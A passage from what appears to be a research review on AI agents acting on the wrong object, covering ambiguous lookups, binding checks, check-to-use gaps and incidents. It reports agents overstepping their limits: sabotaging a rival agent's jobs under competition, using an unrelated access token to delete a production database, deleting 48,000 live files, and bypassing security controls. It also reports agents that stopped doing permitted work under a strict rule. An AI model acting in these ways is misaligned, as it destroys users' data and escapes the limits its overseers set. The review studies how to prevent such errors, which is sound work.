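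Zhao and colleagues changed two things at once. The lookup withholds the accounts, and its error message includes the detail that distinguishes the customers. They did not test returning the full list and instructing the agent to ask for the street. That might have achieved much of the improvement in accuracy, though the agent would still have had access to both customers' data.

Adding a rule to the prompt was not an adequate substitute for fixing the search. In another condition, the original lookup carried a note that other customers might match, and the shop's policy told agents to treat the identity as unresolved until the customer supplied a detail that singled out one account. The two newest models made no wrong-account writes under this policy, but only because they made no writes at all. In the runs with no second customer, they completed 67 of 80 tasks without the note and rule,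 but only 2 with them. The agents could not tell the safe conversations from the risky ones, and the only other proof of identity the shop accepted was an email address, which the simulated customers lacked.

### How common such lookups are

Lookups that return only the first match seem to be rare in tools built for agents. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the source code of 418 lookup tools from agent toolkits, benchmarks and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. They found four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks, in which several records could share the search key but the tool returned only one.

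Tools that leave out matches beyond some limit are much more common. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that cap their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign that more records existed. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, so they would show both of two customers with the same name, but they could omit the one the user meant if the matches exceeded the limit. None of the 82 capped benchmark tools indicated that more records existed, so agents' benchmark scores may partly reflect poor lookups. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, and one researcher agreed with the model's labels for 18 of 20 tools. The survey therefore shows that the problem exists in published tools, but not how often agents run into it.

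First-match lookups also exist outside software written for agents. Okta's *Search Users* describes a search that companies can use in automated workflows to find users of the help-desk service Zendesk. One setting returns every matching user, and the other returns only the first. Okta recommends the first-match setting "when you're looking for a specific user", which is when a second match with the same name would matter.

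Many of these faults would be easy to repair. In 73 of the 85 silent tools, the underlying service reported that more records existed, but the tool discarded that information before the agent could see it. Stripe's tool for listing customers, for instance, drops the "has_more" field that Stripe itself supplies.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't yet give developers a standard way to mark search results as incomplete. Under MCP's *Pagination* (2026), a server can return long lists in pages and mark that another page follows, but only for lists of its own tools, prompts and resources. The result of a tool call has no equivalent field. MCP's *Tools* (2026) includes a marker with the value "complete", but it means that the call needs no further input, so a search that returned one of two matches could still carry it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a standard flag for partial results.

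A flag would help only if agents act on it. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of an MCP service that shortens long tool results for coding agents. The agents could request the next part, but in these logs they never did. The pattern did not hold in two other collections of logs, and the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment always opened the second record. In that experiment, however, agents needed only one short call to get the missing record, while a coding agent may receive fifty file names at once. When a search supplies the target of a deletion or a payment, it is safer to return all the plausible matches in the first reply, or to withhold the identifiers until one record remains.

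The order of the matches probably matters less than whether the right file is among them. Petrova and colleagues gave five language models a list of files and asked which one contained the relevant code. Sorting by keywords raised the share of lists with the right file first from 50% to at least 70%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than three points, because the models could find the file further down. The keyword search missed the right file in 221 of 500 tasks, often because the file's path shared no words with the request. A tool that returns "every match" can therefore still leave out the file the user meant.

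### What a street check needs

A check like the street check works only if the user knows a detail that differs between the records. Most people know their own address, but a user who wants an old launch plan deleted may not remember who last edited it. Two relatives with the same name and address would get an error from the shop's lookup and need another way to be told apart. There is less reason to hide the candidates when they are files in the user's own storage, since the user is allowed to see them all. A list with titles, owners and dates would usually be enough.

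The check also relies on the user being honest, because it opens the account to anyone who supplies the right street, and an address is easy to find. Zhao and colleagues therefore state that a shop would need separate authentication. Under the Model Context Protocol, an identifier that a tool returns likewise gives its holder no authority, so a server should check the caller's permission each time someone uses it.

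Another weakness of having the agent pass on the answer is that the lookup would accept a street the agent took from an email instead of asking the customer. In the newest version of MCP, a tool that needs a choice, a confirmation or a credential from the user can return a request for it instead of a result, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. The application can then show the user a form and repeat the call with the answer, so the agent doesn't have to supply the street.

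Only the owner of a lookup can add this kind of check. A company that runs its own customer database can add it right away, but a developer whose agent uses dozens of outside services has to wait for each provider or write a wrapper that retrieves every match and compares them. The wrapper works only if the provider's service returns all the matches or at least indicates when its results are incomplete.

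### When listing a candidate invites misuse

Showing an agent more objects could create a new problem. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested pairs of agents that shared a system for building and releasing software. Each agent had to finish its own release before a deadline. Its written assignment covered only its own jobs, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other agent's jobs.

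Kanchi varied whether the prompt listed actions on the other agent's jobs as options, whether it stated what those actions would achieve, and whether the agent earned more by beating the other one. The tool for interfering was available throughout. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
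| Action not listed (each of four conditions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became safer when a search listed the second record, because the agents in the two studies made different kinds of error. A request to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation is ambiguous when two reservations match, and listing both lets the agent see the ambiguity. Kanchi's agents knew which jobs were theirs. The list gave them a way to get ahead by disadvantaging another agent, and they took it only when there was a competitive reward or a stated benefit. The result is a reason to keep objects outside the agent's assignment off a menu of suggested actions,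 but it gives little reason to hide a second match for the user's own words.

One exception to the finding came from an earlier, smaller trial, in which GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs without a listed action. In two of the main experiment's unlisted conditions, GLM-5 returned no text in about 30% of its calls, so some of its zeros may reflect missing responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 runs, even when the action was listed and its benefit stated. Their responses usually included the objection that interfering would harm the other agent or be unfair.

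A search tool that left out everything outside the agent's task could show a single match when there are several, just as filtering candidates by permission can. A lookup can avoid both problems by counting all the matches and releasing an identifier only after the user has said which one they mean and the server has confirmed that it falls within the agent's task.

Shortening the list also does not remove the agent's ability to interfere. In a second simulation, where agents handled security incidents, Kanchi added a program that refused any call on an incident assigned to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had interfered in 27 of 40 runs without the program and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24, but no interference got through once it was added. An agent could still push its rival back in the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, since it was then acting on the right object and within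 its assignment.

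## How often agents act on the wrong object

A binding check takes work to build and interrupts users with questions, so it is worth having only if wrong-object actions cause a large enough share of the harm agents do. If agents mostly do damage by taking actions nobody asked for, developers would do better to work on call checks and narrower permissions.

No published study appears to measure how often agents act on the wrong object in ordinary use. In Babu and Indukuri's test, agents without a gate did so in 24% to 26% of runs, and in the online-shop test, agents changed the wrong customer's account. But the researchers designed both sets of tasks to provoke such errors. A company could not work out the rate from its logs alone, because they record which file an agent deleted but not which one the user meant. It would also have to ask users, some of whom would not yet know about the mistake.

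### Wrong object or excess scope

Many reports of agents doing damage describe excess scope, where an agent does more than the user asked. If a user says "delete the old launch plan" and the agent deletes the current plan instead, it has acted on the wrong object. If it deletes the old plan and then everything else in the folder, it has exceeded its scope. An agent also exceeds its scope if it deletes a plan it was only asked to summarize.

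A binding check can only test a mention in the request. An action that exceeds the request often doesn't come from any mention, so a call check or a narrow permission usually has to stop it.

When an instruction refers to a set of objects, misreading the reference is hard to separate from exceeding the request. If an agent told to "clean up old branches" includes one branch too many, it has done both. A binding check could help if it showed the user the whole set before the agent deleted anything.

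### Errors in simulated offices

*AutoBuddy* (2026) provides the closest thing to a general rate. It tested always-on agents that look for work in a simulated workplace and then carry it out. The agents acted on the wrong record, audience or channel in 10.2% of the 4,943 tasks they attempted, and in 20.7% of those involving collaboration, such as messages and shared documents. About half of all attempts succeeded. In 15.0%, the agents reached the right target but produced wrong or incomplete content, and in 17.9% they stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked.

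That category also includes errors other than wrong-object actions, such as sending a message to only some of the right people or updating an existing document when the request called for a new one. The true share of wrong-object actions in this simulation was therefore probably below 10.2%. The agents also had to discover the tasks themselves, which may be harder than following a direct instruction that names the object.

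*OfficePrism* (2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks, and the best system failed 101 of them. It typically picked the wrong one of two similarly named records or searched with a slightly wrong filter. Of the failures in what the system wrote to the database, 60% involved either the wrong record or the wrong value. The paper doesn't separate the two in that figure, but its explanation that the agent "finds the object but writes the wrong content" suggests that wrong values were common. Checking which record an instruction refers to could catch a wrong record, but not a wrong value in the right one.

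### When the agent never finds the right item

Fuchs and colleagues looked more closely at where the process goes wrong, using RepoRef, their benchmark of 400 excerpts from real developer chats. In each excerpt, somebody had linked to an item on the code-hosting site GitHub, which could be an issue (a bug report or request), a pull request or a commit (a saved change to the code). The researchers replaced the link with an indirect reference, so that "I opened [link] for this" might become "I opened a ticket for this". The agent had up to ten tool calls to find the item, using 22 tools that could search and read but not change anything. The original link serves as the correct answer because it shows which item the speaker meant.

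The best agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, identified 67.0% of the items, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 identified 63.25%. Fuchs and colleagues also recorded whether the right item ever appeared in an agent's results, which distinguishes failing to find the right item from failing to choose it. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Agent | Right answer | Wrong, right item never found | Wrong, right item found | Chose correctly once found |
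|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 268 | 93 | 39 | 87.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 253 | 118 | 29 | about 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 241 | 138 | 21 | 90.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 216 | 170 | 14 | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 208 | 175 | 17 | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 174 | 21 | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 196 | 163 | 41 | 80.9% |

Across these models, 70% to 92% of the failures came before the right item had appeared. Once it had appeared, every model except GPT-5 mini chose it 87% to 91% of the time.

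A check that only compares candidates could therefore have corrected at most 14 to 41 answers out of 400, depending on the model. In the other failures, all the candidates it compared would have been wrong. If two of them scored about equally, the agent would at least ask, and the user could reply "neither". If one scored well above the rest, it would pass the margin test, and only the minimum score could rule it out.

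On 280 of the excerpts, Gemini's accuracy rose with more searching, from 23.2% with one tool call to 63.9% with six and 73.9% with sixteen.

The split between searching and choosing is less exact than it looks in the table. Grok gave the right answer in about 76 cases where the researchers counted the item as never appearing in its results. It may have followed a link in another item's text, or remembered the project from training. If an agent can learn of an item in ways the count misses, some failures in the "never found" column may have been wrong choices.

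Agents that failed to find the right item seldom gave up. Gemini submitted a real but wrong item in 26.2% of all cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39.0%. Among the strong models, GLM-5.1 most often gave no answer, in 10.2% of cases. If the task had been to close or delete the item, most of these failures could have become wrong-object actions. But the agents were told to name an item and a wrong answer had no consequences, so they may have guessed more freely than they would before a deletion.

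One kind of binding check compares the item an agent chose with the date, author, type, status and project that the chat implies. It could work even when the search has missed the right item. Fuchs and colleagues made this comparison for the agents' wrong answers. In one excerpt, the chat implied a pull request from February 2017, but Gemini had picked one from January 2016. For the six models in the table other than Claude Code, 28% to 45% of the wrong answers had such a mismatch. Fuchs and colleagues report mismatches only for wrong answers, so the check might also reject many correct ones.

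Comparing candidates matters more when another object closely resembles the right one. In one chat, a developer wished that the game framework MonoGame kept its mathematics code in a separate project, and another replied that there was already an issue about this. The project had two such issues, an older one and a newer one that restarted the discussion. On excerpts like this, Gemini's accuracy was 63.6% and Claude Code's was 43.6%.

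RepoRef leaves out requests that only the user could clarify, because the researchers discarded any excerpt in which another item fitted as well as the right one. They also chose the 400 excerpts to cover several kinds of difficulty, and stronger models have come out since. A failure rate of one in three on this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate in everyday work. Zhao and colleagues tested the situation that RepoRef excludes, in which two records matched equally well.

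### Unauthorised actions in AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured a wider class of error. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond a user's instruction, and developed them into a benchmark of 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. Each task has an instruction, a list of outcomes that count as completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. The test environment doesn't block those actions, so the benchmark measures whether agents avoid them on their own.

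The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

Every task that Zhang and colleagues tested contains a pressure to overstep, such as a tempting shortcut or a colleague who urges the agent on. Ordinary tasks often contain no such pressure, so they overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised.

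The paper sorts these pressures into 14 types. It doesn't classify the resulting errors as wrong object or excess scope, but they can be roughly classified using its definitions.

| Pressure on the agent | Error it would tend to cause |
|---|---|
| A phrase with two plausible readings | Wrong object, if the phrase refers to one; otherwise the wrong action |
| Information left over from another session; documentation that describes an old path or default | Sometimes a wrong object |
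| Planted commands or forged approvals (two types) | Either |
| An instruction that leaves its extent or the included objects unclear; a similar or urgent item next to the relevant material | Excess scope, usually through extra objects |
| The other seven, including expired instructions, conflicting settings and inconvenient rules | Mostly excess scope |

The paper gives no error rate for each type, so the share of wrong-object actions can't be calculated directly. However, of the 1,315 runs with an unauthorised action, 1,209 (92%) also completed the assigned task. An agent that deletes the wrong launch plan instead of the right one would normally fail the task, so most of these agents probably did what the user asked and then something more. In the other 106 runs, or 1.5% of all runs, the agent took an unauthorised action and failed the task.

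This is only a rough guide to the number of wrong-object actions. An agent might send the right document to the right person and also to a wrong one, or correct its mistake later in the run. Some of the 106 runs may have failed for unrelated reasons, such as running out of steps.

The paper's examples also look more like excess scope. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there in a reply. In another, the user asks the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the unauthorised action is sending a full export that includes unreleased recordings and guest lists. The agent identifies the correct forum in the first case and the correct recipient in the second.

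In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted malicious text (17.6%). They overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they did not. The questions may not have caused the difference, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked too late, only after it had first overstepped.

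### What users complain about

User complaints show some of the ways agents fail outside the laboratory. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for failures in work people had given to an agent. It identified 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which it sorted into 23 categories. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected procedure (11.5%).

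Five of the categories are excess scope in a broad sense: working outside the task, taking consequential steps without permission, bypassing security controls, acting outside an assigned role, and giving other agents too much to do or too much power. Together they account for 956 failures, or 14.4%. In a typical example, which the researchers based on real posts, an agent edited files in other projects after the user had told it to stay in the payments folder.

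None of the 23 categories is specifically for acting on the wrong object. Complaints about it may still appear under other categories, because the model sorting the complaints was told to use the closest category when none fitted well. It could have filed an edit to the wrong document under departing from the expected procedure, and an email to the wrong Alex under exposure of information (2.5%). It was also told to leave out complaints that a model wasn't capable enough, which may have excluded some wrong guesses.

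Some evidence suggests that complaints about wrong-object actions were uncommon in these communities. While developing the categories, Mittal and colleagues had a model search samples of up to 16,350 posts for failures that didn't fit. This added six categories, none of them for wrong-object actions. But the posts came largely from people who use agents for programming, where a user can often give an exact file path. People who ask an agent to email colleagues or update customer records might report different problems.

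Mittal and colleagues point out that the number of posts about a failure doesn't show how often it happens. They surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If an agent sends a contract to the wrong Alex and he doesn't mention it, the user may not find out and so won't post about it.

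*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 130 of them, the model's action did not match what the user wanted. The paper attributes 76 of these to a wrong goal, such as deleting files instead of archiving them, 50 to a wrong scope, and 27 to incorrect use of a tool, with some reports in more than one group. One agent deleted all the project's code, although it had permission to delete only the files it had created.

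Wrong-object actions have no separate group here either, but at least one appears under incorrect tool use. An agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads "~" as that directory. The agent apparently chose the right file, so checking its choice would not have prevented the error, though checking the finished command could have.

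### The deleted database and two smaller incidents

The best-known incident of 2026 is hard to classify. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a delete call that identified the volume only by its ID. The volume held the live data that PocketOS's customers were using.

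Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. It confirms that the call deleted a production volume and states that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". The incident is therefore primarily a case of excess scope. The user had not mentioned a volume to delete, so a check on how the agent interpreted the user's words would have had nothing to examine.

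The agent may also have been mistaken about what it was deleting. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". That reply is the only evidence of what the agent had assumed, and it is weak because a model asked to explain an earlier action can give a plausible reason that played no part in it.

The reply is also unclear about which mistake the agent made. The agent may have believed that the ID belonged to a volume used only for testing, and so picked the wrong object for its own plan. Or it may have known that staging and production shared the volume but expected the call to affect only staging, and so misunderstood the tool. Looking up the volume's environment could have corrected the first mistake but not necessarily the second.

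Either a call check or a narrower permission could have prevented the loss without anyone having to determine what the agent believed. A call check could have blocked the deletion because nobody had requested it. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete storage. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

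PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions through the programming interface can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could.

The two cases from Anthropic's incident log are easier to classify. If the agent told to "cancel my job" picked a colleague's job, it chose the right kind of action but the wrong object, and a binding check that looked up the job's owner could have caught the mistake. The instruction to "clean up old branches" didn't make clear which branches it covered, and the agent could have asked whether the user meant to include the shared server.

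## Whether the object chosen is the object acted on

An agent can choose the right object and still act on another one. It might identify the March launch plan, ask the user to confirm, and ten minutes later delete whatever now has that name. The time between checking an object and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Security engineers call the resulting errors TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") problems. The gap is the strongest objection to relying on a binding check alone, because the check can't detect changes that happen after it finishes.

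Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition for agents that use a web browser. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. If the page is in state s_c when the agent checks it and in state s_u when the action takes effect, the action goes wrong when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A page can therefore change harmlessly. If an advertisement refreshes, the page's state changes, but "click Save" still refers to the same button. The definition works equally well for files and customer records, where s is the state of the storage.

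Few researchers have studied this gap in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and identifies two about it, the paper by Jiang and colleagues and the earlier *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025). Rashidi groups the gap with other faults in which software checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely, such as a permission that remains valid after the subtask it was for ends. In a related flaw, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

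### Paths and handles

Each time a program uses a path such as "Plans/launch-plan.docx", the operating system looks up whichever file is there at that moment. Suppose an agent reads the file at this path and decides to delete it. If a colleague renames that file and saves a new plan under the old name before the delete command runs, the command will remove the new plan.

An open file handle avoids this. When a program opens a file, the operating system follows the path once and gives the program a reference to the file there. The program's reads and writes through that reference all apply to the same file, even if somebody renames it or puts another file at the original path. In this respect, a handle works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

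Jiang and colleagues describe two long-standing remedies in operating systems. A program can get a stable reference to an object early and use it for every later operation, or the system can combine the check and the use into one operation so that nothing can happen between them. The first remedy is harder to apply to deletion on Unix-like systems, where the ordinary delete call takes a name even if the program already has the file open. A careful program therefore holds a handle to the folder and deletes the entry relative to that. Windows lets a program delete a file through the file's own handle.

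A Google Drive file ID is closer to a handle than to a path, because it stays with a document when someone renames it. But the document's contents can still change. Suppose an agent chooses to delete the March launch plan because it is the old plan, and a colleague pastes the new schedule into it while the agent waits for an answer. The ID still leads to the same document, so the agent would delete the file it had chosen even though its reason for deleting it no longer holds.

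A binding check that asks the user a question can lengthen the gap between choosing an object and acting on it. The user may take an hour to answer "Which launch plan?", whereas a browser agent may take ten seconds to plan a click.

### The mirror folder and the 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

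The developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes.

The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to a different place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror. The developer identified the rest as live files.

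The agent correctly identified the old mirror as the intended folder but mistook what was inside it. Suppose the mirror was at C:\mirror and contained a junction called "prices" that led to C:\project\prices (these names are invented). The path C:\mirror\prices\2019.csv begins with the mirror's name, so it appears to refer to a disposable copy, but Windows resolves it to the original file, C:\project\prices\2019.csv. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also attributes the loss to the agent treating the junctions as real folders.

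The junctions were already there at the time of the check, so nothing needed to change before the deletion for this to happen, unlike with the renamed launch plan. In both cases, somebody could check a name and find it correct while the operation reached a different object.

The reported facts allow a rough judgement of which checks would have noticed.

| Check | What it compares | Would it have caught the error? |
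|---|---|---|
| Binding check | The chosen folder with the words "the mirror" | No, the folder was right |
| Call check on the command's text | The command with the user's request | Probably not, since rebuilding the mirror involved deleting the old copy |
| Check on path names | The start of each path with the mirror's path | No, every path began correctly |
| Check on real locations | The place each path leads to with the mirror's own location | Yes, at the first junction |
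| Permission to delete only inside the mirror | The same, if the system resolves junctions first | Yes |
| Count before deletion | The number of files found with the number expected | Yes, if anyone knew the mirror held about 7,300 files |

A call check would also have been difficult because the agent ran a single script that made all 55,550 deletions, at more than 500 a second, instead of submitting each one for approval. A checker outside the script would have had to work out from its code that it followed junctions, and know that the mirror contained some. The most natural place for the comparison was inside the loop, just before each deletion, or in the file system. Rashidi reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that stages an agent's changes and takes snapshots so that users can correct them.

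A folder listing that marked the 614 entries as links and showed where they led might also have helped, because the agent would have had the missing fact before it wrote the script. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the built-in version doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a layer for running Linux programs.

The developer couldn't simply restore the project, because the script had also gone into the folder where Git, the version control program, keeps a project's history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

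The earlier case of the item named "~" has the same structure, because a check comparing the agent's text with the item's name would have found an exact match.

### How "the Save button" becomes a point

An agent that clicks by coordinate turns "the Save button" into a point on a screenshot. The click can miss because the model predicted the wrong point, or because the button moved after the screenshot.

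SafeGround, the system by Wang and colleagues that has a model predict each click ten times, addresses the first of these errors. It divides the screen into small squares, counts how many of the ten points fall in each, and joins neighbouring busy squares into regions. Each region m gets a score S_m, the average share of points per square, and p_m is that score as a fraction of all the regions' scores. The uncertainty combines three measures:

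- the closeness of the top two regions, 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁, with a weight of 0.2;
- the entropy of the shares p_m, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which rises as the points spread over more regions, also with a weight of 0.2;
- the lack of concentration, 1 − Σp_m², with a weight of 0.6.

Suppose six points fall in one square on "Save" and four in one square on "Save as". The three measures are 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48, and their weighted total is about 0.62. If all ten points fall in the same square, the total is close to zero. The agent clicks if the total is at or below a calibrated cut-off, and otherwise defers to a stronger model.

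The test used ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 instructions paired with screenshots of crowded professional software. The most accurate combination, Holo1.5-7B backed by Gemini 3 Pro, used a cut-off meant to keep wrong clicks below 34% of those accepted. This was the strictest limit in the table of combined results, but it is still far too loose for deletions, and it doesn't cover the clicks passed to Gemini.

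To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted clicks are wrong, a developer needs at least 299 accepted examples with no errors (because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). Wang and colleagues calibrated the combined system on a fifth of the benchmark, or about 316 examples, so they could have certified a 1% limit only if the model had been right on nearly all of them.

The guarantee assumes that later clicks resemble the calibration examples, an assumption known as exchangeability that can fail when developers redesign an application. The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted clicks, so it could be met even if errors were concentrated on a few dangerous buttons. A smaller weakness is that the proof covers a cut-off fixed in advance, but the procedure tries every possible cut-off on the same examples and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes the stated 95%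 somewhat optimistic. Still, the average error rate stayed below the chosen limit in repeated tests on held-out examples.

The main limitation for the check-to-use gap is that all ten predictions come from one screenshot. If the list of files scrolls up a row after it is taken, the ten points can all fall on the same spot, where the right row used to be. The uncertainty is then very low, but the click lands on the wrong file. Making ten predictions also takes longer than making one, unless the model runs them in parallel, so the page can have more time to change.

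### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when pages do change. They built nine web pages that changed on a fixed schedule between the agent's observation and its action, and added five real websites that behave similarly. On the Forbes home page, for example, a late-loading advertisement can cover part of the area a reader was about to click. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

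| What changed | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up appears where the article link was | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent checks it against a $600 limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case, which shows that they had almost no defence when a change that mattered occurred. This doesn't mean that ordinary browsing goes wrong nine times in ten, because the researchers chose or built every case to include such a change.

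The layout results support the idea of a stable handle. The three agents that withstood every layout change selected page elements directly instead of clicking at coordinates. They clicked the intended element wherever it had moved, and if it was gone, the action usually failed. Midscene, another agent, could read the page's structure but clicked by position, and it failed every layout case. An agent therefore has to use the stable handle for the action itself, since having it during planning isn't enough.

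Element references did not help with the other two kinds of change. When the ticket price rose, the "Buy" button still belonged to the right ticket. The agent therefore acted on the correct object (e = e*) under the definition of wrong-object actions, but the user's condition no longer held. A check of the object's identity would pass, so the agent also has to recheck the price.

The researchers propose checking the page again immediately before each action. When the agent observes the page, a monitor starts recording changes to the page's elements and text, and to their sizes. If the monitor has recorded no changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the action goes ahead. If anything relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

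They added this re-check to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each case ten times. Without the re-check, every case failed at least once. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because it didn't give the agent a fresh view of the page. With the re-check, none of the 140 runs failed.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, because every case contained a change and an agent that never acted would also have scored zero. How often the re-check stops an agent over a harmless change would matter more for everyday use. The experiment didn't measure this, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements and similar widgets can cause needless pauses. In the expiry cases, cancelling the action keeps the agent from submitting an expired code but doesn't log the user in.

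The re-check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from around ten seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. A page could still change in that interval, but a harmless page would rarely do so, and an attacker would have trouble predicting when the interval began. Closing the gap completely would require the browser to take part. Jiang and colleagues suggest an interface through which an agent submits an action together with a condition, such as the target's identity and position, and the browser performs the action only if the condition still holds.

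They also consider having a language model check, after the action, whether the result matches what the agent intended. That could stop one wrong click from leading to more, but it comes too late if the first wrong click sends a payment.

Google's published design for its agent in the Chrome browser checks each new site before adding it to a task. If a misplaced click on an advertisement takes the agent to an unrelated shop, the shop would have to pass that check. This is much coarser than comparing the button the agent chose with the button it clicked. If a pop-up moves "Delete" to where "Save" was on a site already in the task, clicking the wrong button wouldn't trigger the check, because the agent hasn't left the site.

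### Gaps between one tool call and the next

Agents that call tools instead of using a screen have the same problem. An agent may read a calendar in one call and book a meeting in the next, assuming the slot is still free. Lilienthal and Hong looked for this pattern in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES and CaMeL. They labelled each task by hand and found that in 56 of them, a later call depended on something an earlier call had read. They didn't count how often the information changed, so calling these 56 tasks "vulnerable" means only that a change could have caused an error.

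They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans with a gap only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tools detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned, because it used the tools' descriptions but not the task. Joining two tools into one worked much better, cutting the average time between the linked calls in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

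With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the true share was far higher both before and after. The 95% reduction in the gap in the combined test is a more dependable result.

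Joining tools saves time because the model no longer reads the first result before the second call runs, but the model then can't check the choice of object. If an agent uses a joined tool to "find the old launch plan and delete it", and the search returns two plans, the model can't notice this before the deletion runs. The tool itself would have to check which object the instruction refers to and stop when more than one fits. It is safer to let the model search and choose first, then join only a final read of the chosen object to the action.

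### Hold on to the object, then compare it again

These cases support binding the mention to a stable handle and comparing the object again at execution. The handle keeps the action from going to a different object when a name or layout changes. The comparison catches changes to the object that the handle doesn't show.

The agent needs to recheck only the facts that made this object the right one. A binding check like Babu and Indukuri's already records those facts as evidence for its threshold-and-margin decision. If the agent chose a launch plan for deletion because nobody had edited it since March, an edit this morning should stop the deletion, but a new comment on an unrelated file should not.

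| Action | What to hold | What to compare just before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a document in cloud storage | The file ID | Title, owner and last edit |
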